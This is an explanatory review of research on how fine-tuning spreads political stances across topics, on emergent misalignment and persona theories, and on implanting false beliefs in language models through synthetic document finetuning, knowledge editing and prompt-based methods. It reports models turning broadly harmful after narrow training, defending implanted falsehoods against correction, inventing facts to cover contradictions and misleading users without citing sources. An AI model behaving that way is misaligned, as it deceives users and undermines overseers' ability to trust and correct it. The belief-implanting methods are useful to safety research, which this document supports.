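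The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at −0.04 for Econ-Right and +0.09 for Econ-Left. The balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning ones did. The original Gemma scored 0.58, a little left of centre, so training on balanced answers may simply have brought it closer to 0.5. The forced-choice results followed the expected order, with Gemma picking the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training. On this evidence, the rightward effect in Gemma is real but depends heavily on the measure used.

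### Does the model infer an author?

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes which kind of person the model's answers resemble. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people and characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Further training on an answer would then make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. People who argue for low taxes on capital also tend to have views on policing, and pretraining text contains both, so training a model on the tax arguments could also shift its answers about policing.

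This idea explains some otherwise strange results. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it also began answering as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues cite the model's statement that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those bird names probably lived when that was true, although the names themselves don't imply it.

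The same group had earlier discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. After they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, the models praised dictators and recommended crimes. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code in the training data as material for a security course. This fits the persona explanation well, because a teacher and a saboteur can write identical code for different reasons.

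Another experiment on GPT-4.1 changed only the style of the text. A smaller OpenAI model rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. An automatic rater labelled nearly all of the rewrites politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass quiz. The shift was smaller but still present when half the training text was Wallace's original prose. Since the excerpts contained hardly any political positions to copy, the shift most likely came from an association between that style and certain views. However, a language model wrote the imitations and may have passed on some of its own traits.

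A simpler rival explanation is that pretraining text tends to group right-wing positions together and left-wing positions together, so training on one position could strengthen others in its group without the model inferring an author. The two explanations usually predict the same shifts, but their predictions differ when a persona has mixed politics, as Music-Classical's professor does. That model moved right on personal relationships (−0.18) and gave some extreme answers about transgender people, but it moved slightly left on the environment (+0.09). A person with those tastes could plausibly hold that combination of views, while a shift along a single left-right scale could not produce it. Still, some of these shifts are small, and it is easy to describe a fitting character after seeing the results.

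Another of Graham and colleagues' findings favours plain association. They asked the economics models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 44.5% of the time, Econ-Right 49% and Econ-Left 36%. Right-trained models also chose starboard over port more often, while choices between east and west didn't change. The word "right" connects economics with direction, but the persona explanation doesn't predict this effect, because a free-market economist has no reason to prefer starboard.

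*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports a more direct failure of the persona account. Terry trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, to name either Southern or coastal American teams as its favourite, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, both moved away from the original model in similar ways, with more support for gun rights and for abortion, and neither had a clear partisan lean. Some answers also made little sense. When asked to explain a score of 1 out of 9 for supporting gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the score and sometimes replied that it should have been a 9.

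Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to express opinions at all, since the original model usually denied having any. A persona was also unlikely to form from his data, because every example used the same question, "What's your favorite sports team?", and the answers named nearly 100 different teams, which no real fan would do. A better test would be to train a model on conversations with one consistent fan and then ask it the same political questions.

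### Distance from the training data

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that training on liberal and conservative conversations shifted answers less on questions further in meaning from the training data, although it still affected a practical task that tested for gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming changed answers to closely related questions but not performance on practical tasks. These effects are more gradual than we would expect if fine-tuning replaced one character with another, because the new character should then appear almost everywhere.

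In Graham and colleagues' results, the shift fades less consistently with distance from the training subject. Econ-Right moved about as far on criminal justice as on new economics questions, or slightly further. The two subjects have little content in common, but American politics ties them closely together, so the spread may depend on how closely subjects are linked politically.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before harmful training, they measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal activations. After training, closer prompts got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed models without the harmful training to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

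Models vary widely around that average, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another. The result also rules out only a crude version of the persona account, in which the new character takes over completely. The character could still come out more strongly when a prompt resembles the training data.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found damage that a change of character would not explain. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while role-playing 100 different people. GPT-4o originally gave answers at the ends of the scale 19% of the time, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The same character's answers also became less consistent when the questions were repeated. Similar damage could explain Econ-Right's extreme answers on left-wing prompts, though nobody has tested the politically tuned models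 for it.

The best causal evidence for a persona comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had the model process identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Even before any harmful training, the differences in its activations gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

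This is strong evidence that a representation of who is speaking can drive behaviour across subjects. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect on its spread to other subjects. A contrast between reckless and cautious speakers is also quite different from one between conservatives and progressives.

### Political neurons

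Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism behind this spread in political models. Using partisan answers that Chen and colleagues had written on six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each of four small models on each topic. They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, in the two versions. Neurons whose activity differed strongly on all six topics counted as general political neurons and made up about 4.35% of the total, while those tied to individual topics made up about 0.65%.

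To test whether the neurons affected the model's answers, Zhang and colleagues copied the neurons' activity from a right-trained model into the original model as it wrote an answer. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved answers to the right on all the topics, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected answers on their own topic.

They then repeated the right-leaning training with the general neurons frozen. In Llama-3.1-8B, their measure of spread to other topics fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing random neurons didn't help. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as about 20%, which matches the drop of 0.21 on the scale. That is about a third of the original spread, so most of it remained.

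This is evidence that the models have a shared political component, but it doesn't show whether they infer an author with particular politics or simply associate views on the same side with each other, since either would produce such a component. The test prompts, like those of Chen and colleagues, also told the model to take a side, so the neurons may partly control how it follows that instruction.

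### Limiting the spread

Diluting the training data reduced these shifts but did not eliminate them. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal number of neutral answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. Econ-Right's average shift shrank to −0.02 and remained significant on only two of ten subjects. Econ-Left's average shift halved to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten. The leftward shift may have been harder to dilute because the original GPT-4.1 leans left. A company that relied on mixing could end up with a model whose unintended shifts mostly go in one direction.

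Gentler training may not help much either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering advice on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. If p is the rate on the trained subject and q the rate on another, they found that approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so the behaviour spread less only when the model also learned it less well.

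Training only a few late layers changed the line for unsafe advice. From medicine to home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Flattery spread almost completely either way. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test political views, so it isn't clear which of these patterns a political stance would follow.

The system prompt used in training may also matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 small models on habits such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from those of its default persona, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. If politics works the same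 way, an organisation that wants a partisan character without changing its ordinary assistant should train the character under a distinctive prompt, rather than train the default assistant directly, as a company does when it fine-tunes it on HR answers.

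## Making a model believe a false fact

Most of the experiments so far trained models on opinions and then checked which side the models took. A religious school that wants a young-Earth assistant has a harder problem, because its model has already learned from an enormous amount of text that the Earth is billions of years old.

To study how to make a model believe something false, researchers have used small falsehoods that are easy to check. A favourite example is that cakes should be baked at 450°F (232°C), when they usually bake at about 350°F (177°C). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest comparison of methods for instilling such beliefs, based on the belief depth each method produced.

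### Three ways to change one fact

The simplest method is to state the claim in the system prompt. To test prompting fairly, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts as convincing as possible for each claim, and kept the most effective one.

Knowledge editing changes selected weights directly. The version they tested, AlphaEdit, treats a weight matrix W inside the model as a lookup table. When the model processes the words "the optimal temperature for cake baking", its activations at the end of the phrase act as a key k, and the matrix turns this key into a value Wk that leads to the answer "350°F". AlphaEdit calculates a change Δ to the matrix so that

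(W + Δ)k = v′ and ΔK₀ ≈ 0

where v′ is a value that leads to "450°F", and K₀ is a collection of keys for other knowledge. The second condition keeps the edit from disturbing that other knowledge.

This kind of editing works best for short statements that link one thing to another. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant a whole account with reasons and consequences, so they split each account into single sentences and edited them into the model one by one. A sentence like "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too vague because it doesn't say which amendment. But adding the missing details also changes the key, which then represents those details as well as the subject. Rewriting each claim in up to 100 different ways did not reliably help.

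The third method is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on thousands of machine-generated documents, all written as if the claim were true. It takes more resources than the other two methods, but it is the only one that produced anything like deep belief.

### From an imagined world to 40,000 documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to study SDF as a general way to change beliefs, although it took most of its pipeline from earlier safety research. Slocum and colleagues used a close variant.

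The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. For a false claim about baking cakes, Wang and colleagues added other bad advice, such as using frozen butter. The description also has to settle side questions, such as whether a year on Earth would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Otherwise, the documents could contradict one another.

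A language model then condenses the description into a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, including textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It turns each type into more specific ideas, such as a safety manual for a hotel kitchen. It writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and revises every draft.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the description of the imagined world, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision increased belief only modestly.

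The mistake suggested that consistency matters a great deal. Slocum and colleagues confirmed this by improving poor documents one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent, or having them state the claim more directly, substantially increased the model's belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect. It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

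In the last step, the software uses LoRA to train a finished assistant to predict the text of the 40,000 documents, as in pretraining. The documents average about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and cost about $80 per claim to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A model trained only on these documents tends to bring up the claim in answers about other subjects. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in 40,000 pages of ordinary web text and by putting the same short tag before every synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag. The model then learns to bring up the claim mainly after the tag, which doesn't appear in normal conversations.

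Models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, from 1 to 20,000. This variety made little difference on direct questions about the claim but a large difference on practical tasks and estimates. Paraphrases of a single passage seem to teach a model the answer to a question, while documents about ovens, kitchens and recipes also teach it where the answer applies.

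### Twenty-four claims and how to test them

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Grade | Example of an implanted claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
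| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The grades are rough, since "egregious" covers both the cake claim and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

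Belief depth has three parts. The first is generality, meaning that the model uses the claim where it is relevant, even if nobody mentions it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a chain of assumptions. The model might write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate the bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The operating temperature affects how long ovens last, so a model that believes the 450°F claim should base its estimate on that higher temperature.

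The second part is robustness, meaning that the model maintains the claim when it scrutinizes the claim itself and when others argue against it. The third is internal representation, meaning that the model's activations represent the claim in the same way as genuine knowledge.

For the behavioural tests, Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and Slocum and colleagues left out ambiguous answers. If six out of ten answers fit 450°F, two fit 350°F and two don't reveal a temperature, the score is six out of eight, or 75%. Because the scores cover only answers that showed some belief, they overstate the share of all answers that the false claim affects.

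### Using the claim

On Fermi estimates and questions about consequences, the prompted and SDF models usually reasoned from the false claim, while the edited models mostly didn't. The results were the same on practical tasks, except that models used the egregious claims less often.

Some effects were only distantly related to the training documents. Models trained on the inverse cube law gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. SDF models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their training documents were in English.

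The high scores for events after the model's training cutoff are less impressive than they look, because the model often rated the false version as more likely even before it was trained to believe it. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising, newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and false versions in which the event never happened.

Prompting scores about as well as SDF on these tests. But a prompted model always has the claim in its input, so we would expect it to use the claim even if it doesn't believe it in any deeper sense. The two methods differ when someone challenges the claim.

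### Defending the claim

One challenge was a system message telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In one example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Kansas voters had passed an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. Voters had actually rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model gave the true result, while the SDF model repeated the false one, including the invented vote share.

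They also asked models to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted claim. In the Kansas case, they told the SDF model that the text came from another language model with some false beliefs. The SDF model raised a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

In a third challenge, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave in, while SDF models mostly held their position. Some SDF models tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented world.

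Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason more, such as asking for up to 30 steps or fixing the number of tokens. In one case, Qwen noted that 350°F is common advice, weighed the two temperatures over nearly 1,000 tokens, and chose the implanted 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims during their reasoning at most 10% of the time.

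This may reflect how companies train reasoning models more than how deep the beliefs are. Slocum and colleagues point out that this training may not reward a model for questioning what it already takes to be true. They also stopped at 1,200 tokens, because Qwen repeated itself beyond that. The result may not carry over to the best current models, which can work usefully on a problem for hours.

Evidence weakened the implanted beliefs much more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But when Slocum and colleagues had the search results support the false claim instead, the untrained Llama, which had the correct belief, shifted toward the claim by a similar amount. Models seem to defer to retrieved documents whichever side they support, so the drop in belief is not good evidence of hidden disbelief. Ordinary web search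 would therefore be more likely than a persistent user to move a young-Earth assistant off its trained belief.

### Why egregious claims stay brittle

SDF worked worst on the egregious claims. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when it had to criticise a text stating it.

Wang and colleagues had found the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their strictest test, they described both the true world and the false one to the model and asked which was more likely. Belief in the false claims fell steadily as the claims became less plausible, and the model trained on a false law of gravity picked the true law.

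How well a model learns a false claim depends partly on how probable the claim was under the model beforehand. Slocum and colleagues gave the original Llama multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each false option. That probability correlated at around 0.6 with SDF's success on four of five measures.

A plausible explanation is that pretraining supports a basic fact in many contexts. The inverse-square law of gravity underlies calculations of orbits, tides and satellites, and the synthetic documents cover only some of these. The model can solve a physics problem with the formula from the documents. When asked to find mistakes, it also draws on its other knowledge, most of which still fits the inverse-square law. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

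Training on more distinct documents can partly compensate for a claim's implausibility. One egregious claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore this" comment. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, repeating each many times, belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50%. For more plausible claims, the smaller set worked about as well.

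In open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, belief in the false claims stayed level or rose with size. GPT-4.1, the most capable model Slocum and colleagues tried, took up the claims especially well, though they had to train it on synthetic conversations because OpenAI's service didn't accept plain documents. All of these models are now much less capable than the best ones.

### Reading belief from the activations

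A model could defend a claim in every conversation and still represent it internally as false. To check for this, researchers use truth probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations at the end of a statement, written as a list of numbers h, and computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that known true statements score close to 1 and known false ones close to 0.

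Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general knowledge questions and applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted claim. They counted a success when the probe got both statements backwards, for example by classifying the statement with 450°F as true and the one with 350°F as false. This happened often with both SDF and prompting for most claims that were not egregious. Wang and colleagues had found a similar result for SDF with a simpler probe based on correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish.

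The probe classified the false claim as true in the prompted models, yet they often dropped the claim as soon as someone challenged it. A standard probe may therefore detect what a model treats as true in the current context, which is not necessarily what it would keep asserting when challenged.

The adversarial probe is a stricter test. It tests whether any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Without the implanted truths, the probe could succeed just by detecting which subjects had appeared in synthetic documents.

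This probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. So the most plausible falsehoods were indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, at least to a linear probe.

A trace doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. Someone might remember which facts they learned at school and which from a newspaper without doubting either. The synthetic documents also used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected those words. When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The first kind might indicate doubt about the claim, but the second could be a side effect of how the documents were written.

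If the probe misses a claim, that doesn't prove the model believes it either. The probe is linear, so a more flexible classifier might find a difference in the activations that the probe can't.

### Belief or pretence

The hardest objection to this work concerns the tests. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that measurement is the central problem, because language models have a loose collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that anyone can look up.

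A replication of Wang and colleagues' method on Llama 3.3 70B, using a false claim about honey spoiling, got broadly similar results. But the unmodified model, when simply told to pretend to believe the claim, scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' main measures, higher than the fine-tuned model. It still scored at or near 100% when the prompt also included a warning about false training or a description of the truth. The unmodified model obviously didn't believe the claim, so these measures can't distinguish belief from instructed role-play.

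Later tests by Slocum and colleagues answer part of this objection. The researchers also told a model to pretend, and it did well on direct questions but badly when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning. This conflicts with the result behind the objection, even though both come from Llama 3.3 70B. The exact wording of the instruction may explain the difference, which would suggest that the tests are fragile.

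A better way to test whether a model believes a false claim or is only pretending to is to make the false answer harmful. A pretending model should drop the claim when its answer could hurt someone, but a model that believes the claim has no reason to. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues found that the pretending model dropped the claim much more often than the SDF model did.

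The Alignment Forum post describes a similar attempt with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, but it didn't give the expected result. A reply to the post suggests that the fine-tuned model had never learned the claim properly. But the post also reports that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced harmful answers in a scenario it had described as fictional in its reasoning. Models therefore don't always stop role-playing when their answers would be harmful, so even in this test pretence can look like belief.

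There is fairly good evidence that SDF produces more than role-play when the claim is plausible. The evidence is much weaker for egregiously false claims, since the model may use the claim in one setting and reject it in another.

### Documents that deny their own claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a clear warning would stop a model from believing the false documents it was trained on. They added a line to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were untrue. The warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to the others. The training still worked even though the models, when asked directly, easily recognised that such documents were unreliable.

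Researchers named this effect negation neglect in 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, on documents containing invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had several sentences of denial before and after the story. Average belief across six claims still rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% from documents without denials. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead of training on them, belief was only 15.3%.

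Belief depended on how the documents denied the claim. When they negated it within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. In the earlier documents, most sentences described the victory as real, and only the surrounding text said it was false. To predict those sentences well, the model has to learn the story, but it can apparently do that without learning that the story is false. A developer who trains on fact-checks that retell a rumour at length could run into the same problem, although web text usually contains other accounts that would counteract it.

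One kind of warning did work: an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that opened with this instruction. Once they removed it, the model no longer showed the belief. The training had probably changed how the model plays a role, but not its ordinary answers.

### Believing whatever the prompt says

SDF needs new documents and a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims across 31 subjects and wrote documents for each. During training, every document followed a prompt containing its claim. The model, Qwen3-8B, learned to continue as if the claim between the markers were true.

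They then tested the model on claims it had never seen. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model might have to estimate the city's elevation, or plan a trip to Canada's capital that suited the climate and altitude. An answer counted toward the belief rate only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

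On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 to the rate.

Some of that rise comes from the model no longer citing the prompt as the source of the claim. In a smaller experiment with 80 unseen claims, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. Omitting the source makes the answers look more like belief and certainly makes them more misleading to a user, but a model can learn to omit it without believing anything new.

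The implanted claims also held up less well when challenged. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The model stuck to its claim more often than a model with an ordinary prompt did, but less often than models trained with SDF on that particular claim.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt. This improved the scores, including under pushback, but they stayed below those of ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the improved scores are also harder to trust, because the reward was nearly the same as the measure used to score the model.

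They therefore also looked inside the model, using a tool that translates middle-layer activations into words. When the original model processed a false claim, words like "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared often. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true statements. This is better evidence than the answers alone, but a model could still represent falsehood in a way that doesn't produce those particular words.

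Most of the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the belief rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets. The models were also small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. If the method works on larger models, whoever writes the system prompt could change what an assistant takes to be true without retraining it.

### Single facts and worldviews

Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated factual claims and did not test connected systems of belief or values, which they acknowledge as a limitation. To build a young-Earth assistant, developers would have to implant claims about rocks, fossils and starlight that agree with one another. Each of these claims contradicts basic science, and SDF is weakest at implanting claims of that kind. Training on so many falsehoods could also damage the rest of the model's knowledge, and later training might undo the implanted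 claims.

Nearly every test here compares the implanted claim with a true version that the model learned earlier. Value claims such as "taxation is theft" have no agreed true version, so researchers would need other tests to tell whether a model holds such a view deeply or has only learned to recite it.

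## Whether a whole false worldview can be made consistent

According to the coherence argument, a false worldview is much harder to build than a false fact because true claims support one another. For example, a developer who changes the boiling point of water also has to change the facts about cooking times in mountain villages and the design of power stations, or leave contradictions. Those changes conflict with other facts, which have to be changed too, and so on until no contradictions remain.

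Some false claims are harder to make consistent with other facts than others. If the claim is that a golfer turned down a tour he actually joined, only some news reports have to change, but a 6,000-year-old Earth would mean changing most of geology and astronomy.

### Following a young Earth through

Geologists date old rocks by radioactive decay. Half of any amount of uranium-238 turns into lead every 4.47 billion years. If a crystal formed without lead and now has D atoms of this lead for every P atoms of uranium-238, its age is

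t = (1/λ) · ln(1 + D/P), where λ = ln 2 / (4.47 billion years)

The oldest known crystals, from Western Australia, have nearly one lead atom per uranium atom, which dates them to about 4.4 billion years ago. If they were 6,000 years old, they would have about one per million. A language model tuned to hold a young-Earth view could grant the measurement and claim that uranium used to decay over 700,000 times faster. But decay releases heat, and that much decay in 6,000 years would have melted the continents, so the worldview would then need new physics to remove the heat.

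Starlight is also hard to reconcile with a young universe. In 1987 astronomers watched a star explode about 168,000 light years away. The model could account for the light reaching Earth with a shorter distance, a faster speed of light, or light that was created already on its way. The last option would mean that the explosion the astronomers recorded never happened.

Researchers have counted about 60,000 yearly layers of ice in Greenland. Fitting them into 6,000 years would require an average of ten a year. But the acid from Iceland's 1783 Laki eruption lies at the depth we would expect from one layer a year, so the model's account must have layers forming much faster before anyone kept records.

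Oil prospecting turns the question into money. Oil forms when heat breaks down organic matter in buried rock, and geologists estimate the converted fraction as

fraction = 1 − e^(−kt), where k = A · e^(−E/RT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E describe the reaction. With typical values (A = 10¹⁴ per second, E = 218 kilojoules per mole), rock at 120°C converts about half its organic matter in 20 million years and 0.02% in 6,000 years. A model that consistently used the young age would report almost no oil in productive rock, and its owner would drill in the wrong places. The model could avoid this error by assuming a faster reaction, which would contradict laboratory measurements, or by using 20 million years for this one calculation, which would contradict its own claim about the rock's age.

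The one way for the model to avoid all four problems is to say that the world began 6,000 years ago with the lead, the layers, the light and the oil already in place. No measurement could refute that, and the worldview would be consistent. But to find oil, the model would still have to calculate as if the Earth were old. The false claim would affect what the model says about the Earth's age and almost nothing else, so the claim would fail the test of breadth for a worldview.

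Real models repair contradictions less neatly. Sutradhar and Roger gave one of their models, a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user mentioned Apple's actual history, which starts in California in 1976, the model invented a 2006 rebranding of the California headquarters to explain the discrepancy. In the same answer, it said a designer had drawn the Apple logo in 1977, 18 years before the supposed founding. A stronger model would probably contradict itself less often, but it would still have to invent facts to fit the false claim with the actual history.

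### Whether neighbouring beliefs move

If training a model on one false claim also changed its related beliefs to match, a developer could implant a whole false worldview by training on a few central claims. One experiment tested this by applying SDF to Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The false claims were wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical results that depend on location.

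The experimenter measured belief with a truth probe whose weights are simply the model's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones. For each claim there were 20 statements that the claim made more likely, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated controls. For instance, a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. The table gives the average change in probability after training:

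| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Variable mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, the consequences of the false claims shifted in the expected direction every time, but some unrelated controls shifted too. The controls were steadier in the larger model, but the change clearly reached the consequences for only one of the three claims. For the other two, the model held the false claim while its related beliefs stayed mostly unchanged, which, according to the coherence argument, should lead to contradictions.

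The probe is imprecise, though. It gave the claim about the dwarf planet a probability of 0.94 in the 3B model before any training, so it may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should also add up to 1, but for the claim's consequences they added up to 1.20 on average in the same untrained model, so models of this size are not coherent even before training.

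Training on the false claims also weakened the distinction between true and false statements on unrelated subjects. In the 8B model, the gap between the average probabilities of obviously true and obviously false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations did not change the gap, but training on correct mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so false training data can't be the only cause.

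### Losing the line between real and invented

Larger models provide better evidence of this kind of damage. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call it reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. After SDF, a model treats invented things as real even when the training documents never mention them. The researchers gave models a question and the start of its answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where Tavoxidine is a made-up name, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They measured separation as the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones.

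They also tested whether the model still had stable preferences. They had it choose between items in pairs drawn from a set of 500, used its choices to estimate P(x ≻ y), the probability that it prefers x to y, and averaged |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over all pairs. On their scale, a model that always prefers the same item in each pair scores 100, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents that described a model with an unusual behaviour, such as promoting itself, and on documents that presented false facts.

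| Qwen3-14B | Separation, behaviour documents | Preferences, behaviour documents | Separation, false facts | Preferences, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.4 | 65.3 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the finished assistant | 31.4 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| SDF on the base model, then transferred | 69.7 | 44.5 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

After training on the behaviour documents, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, the robot maker in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. Its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. Training on false facts did less damage to the model's judgements about what is real, but just as much to its preferences.

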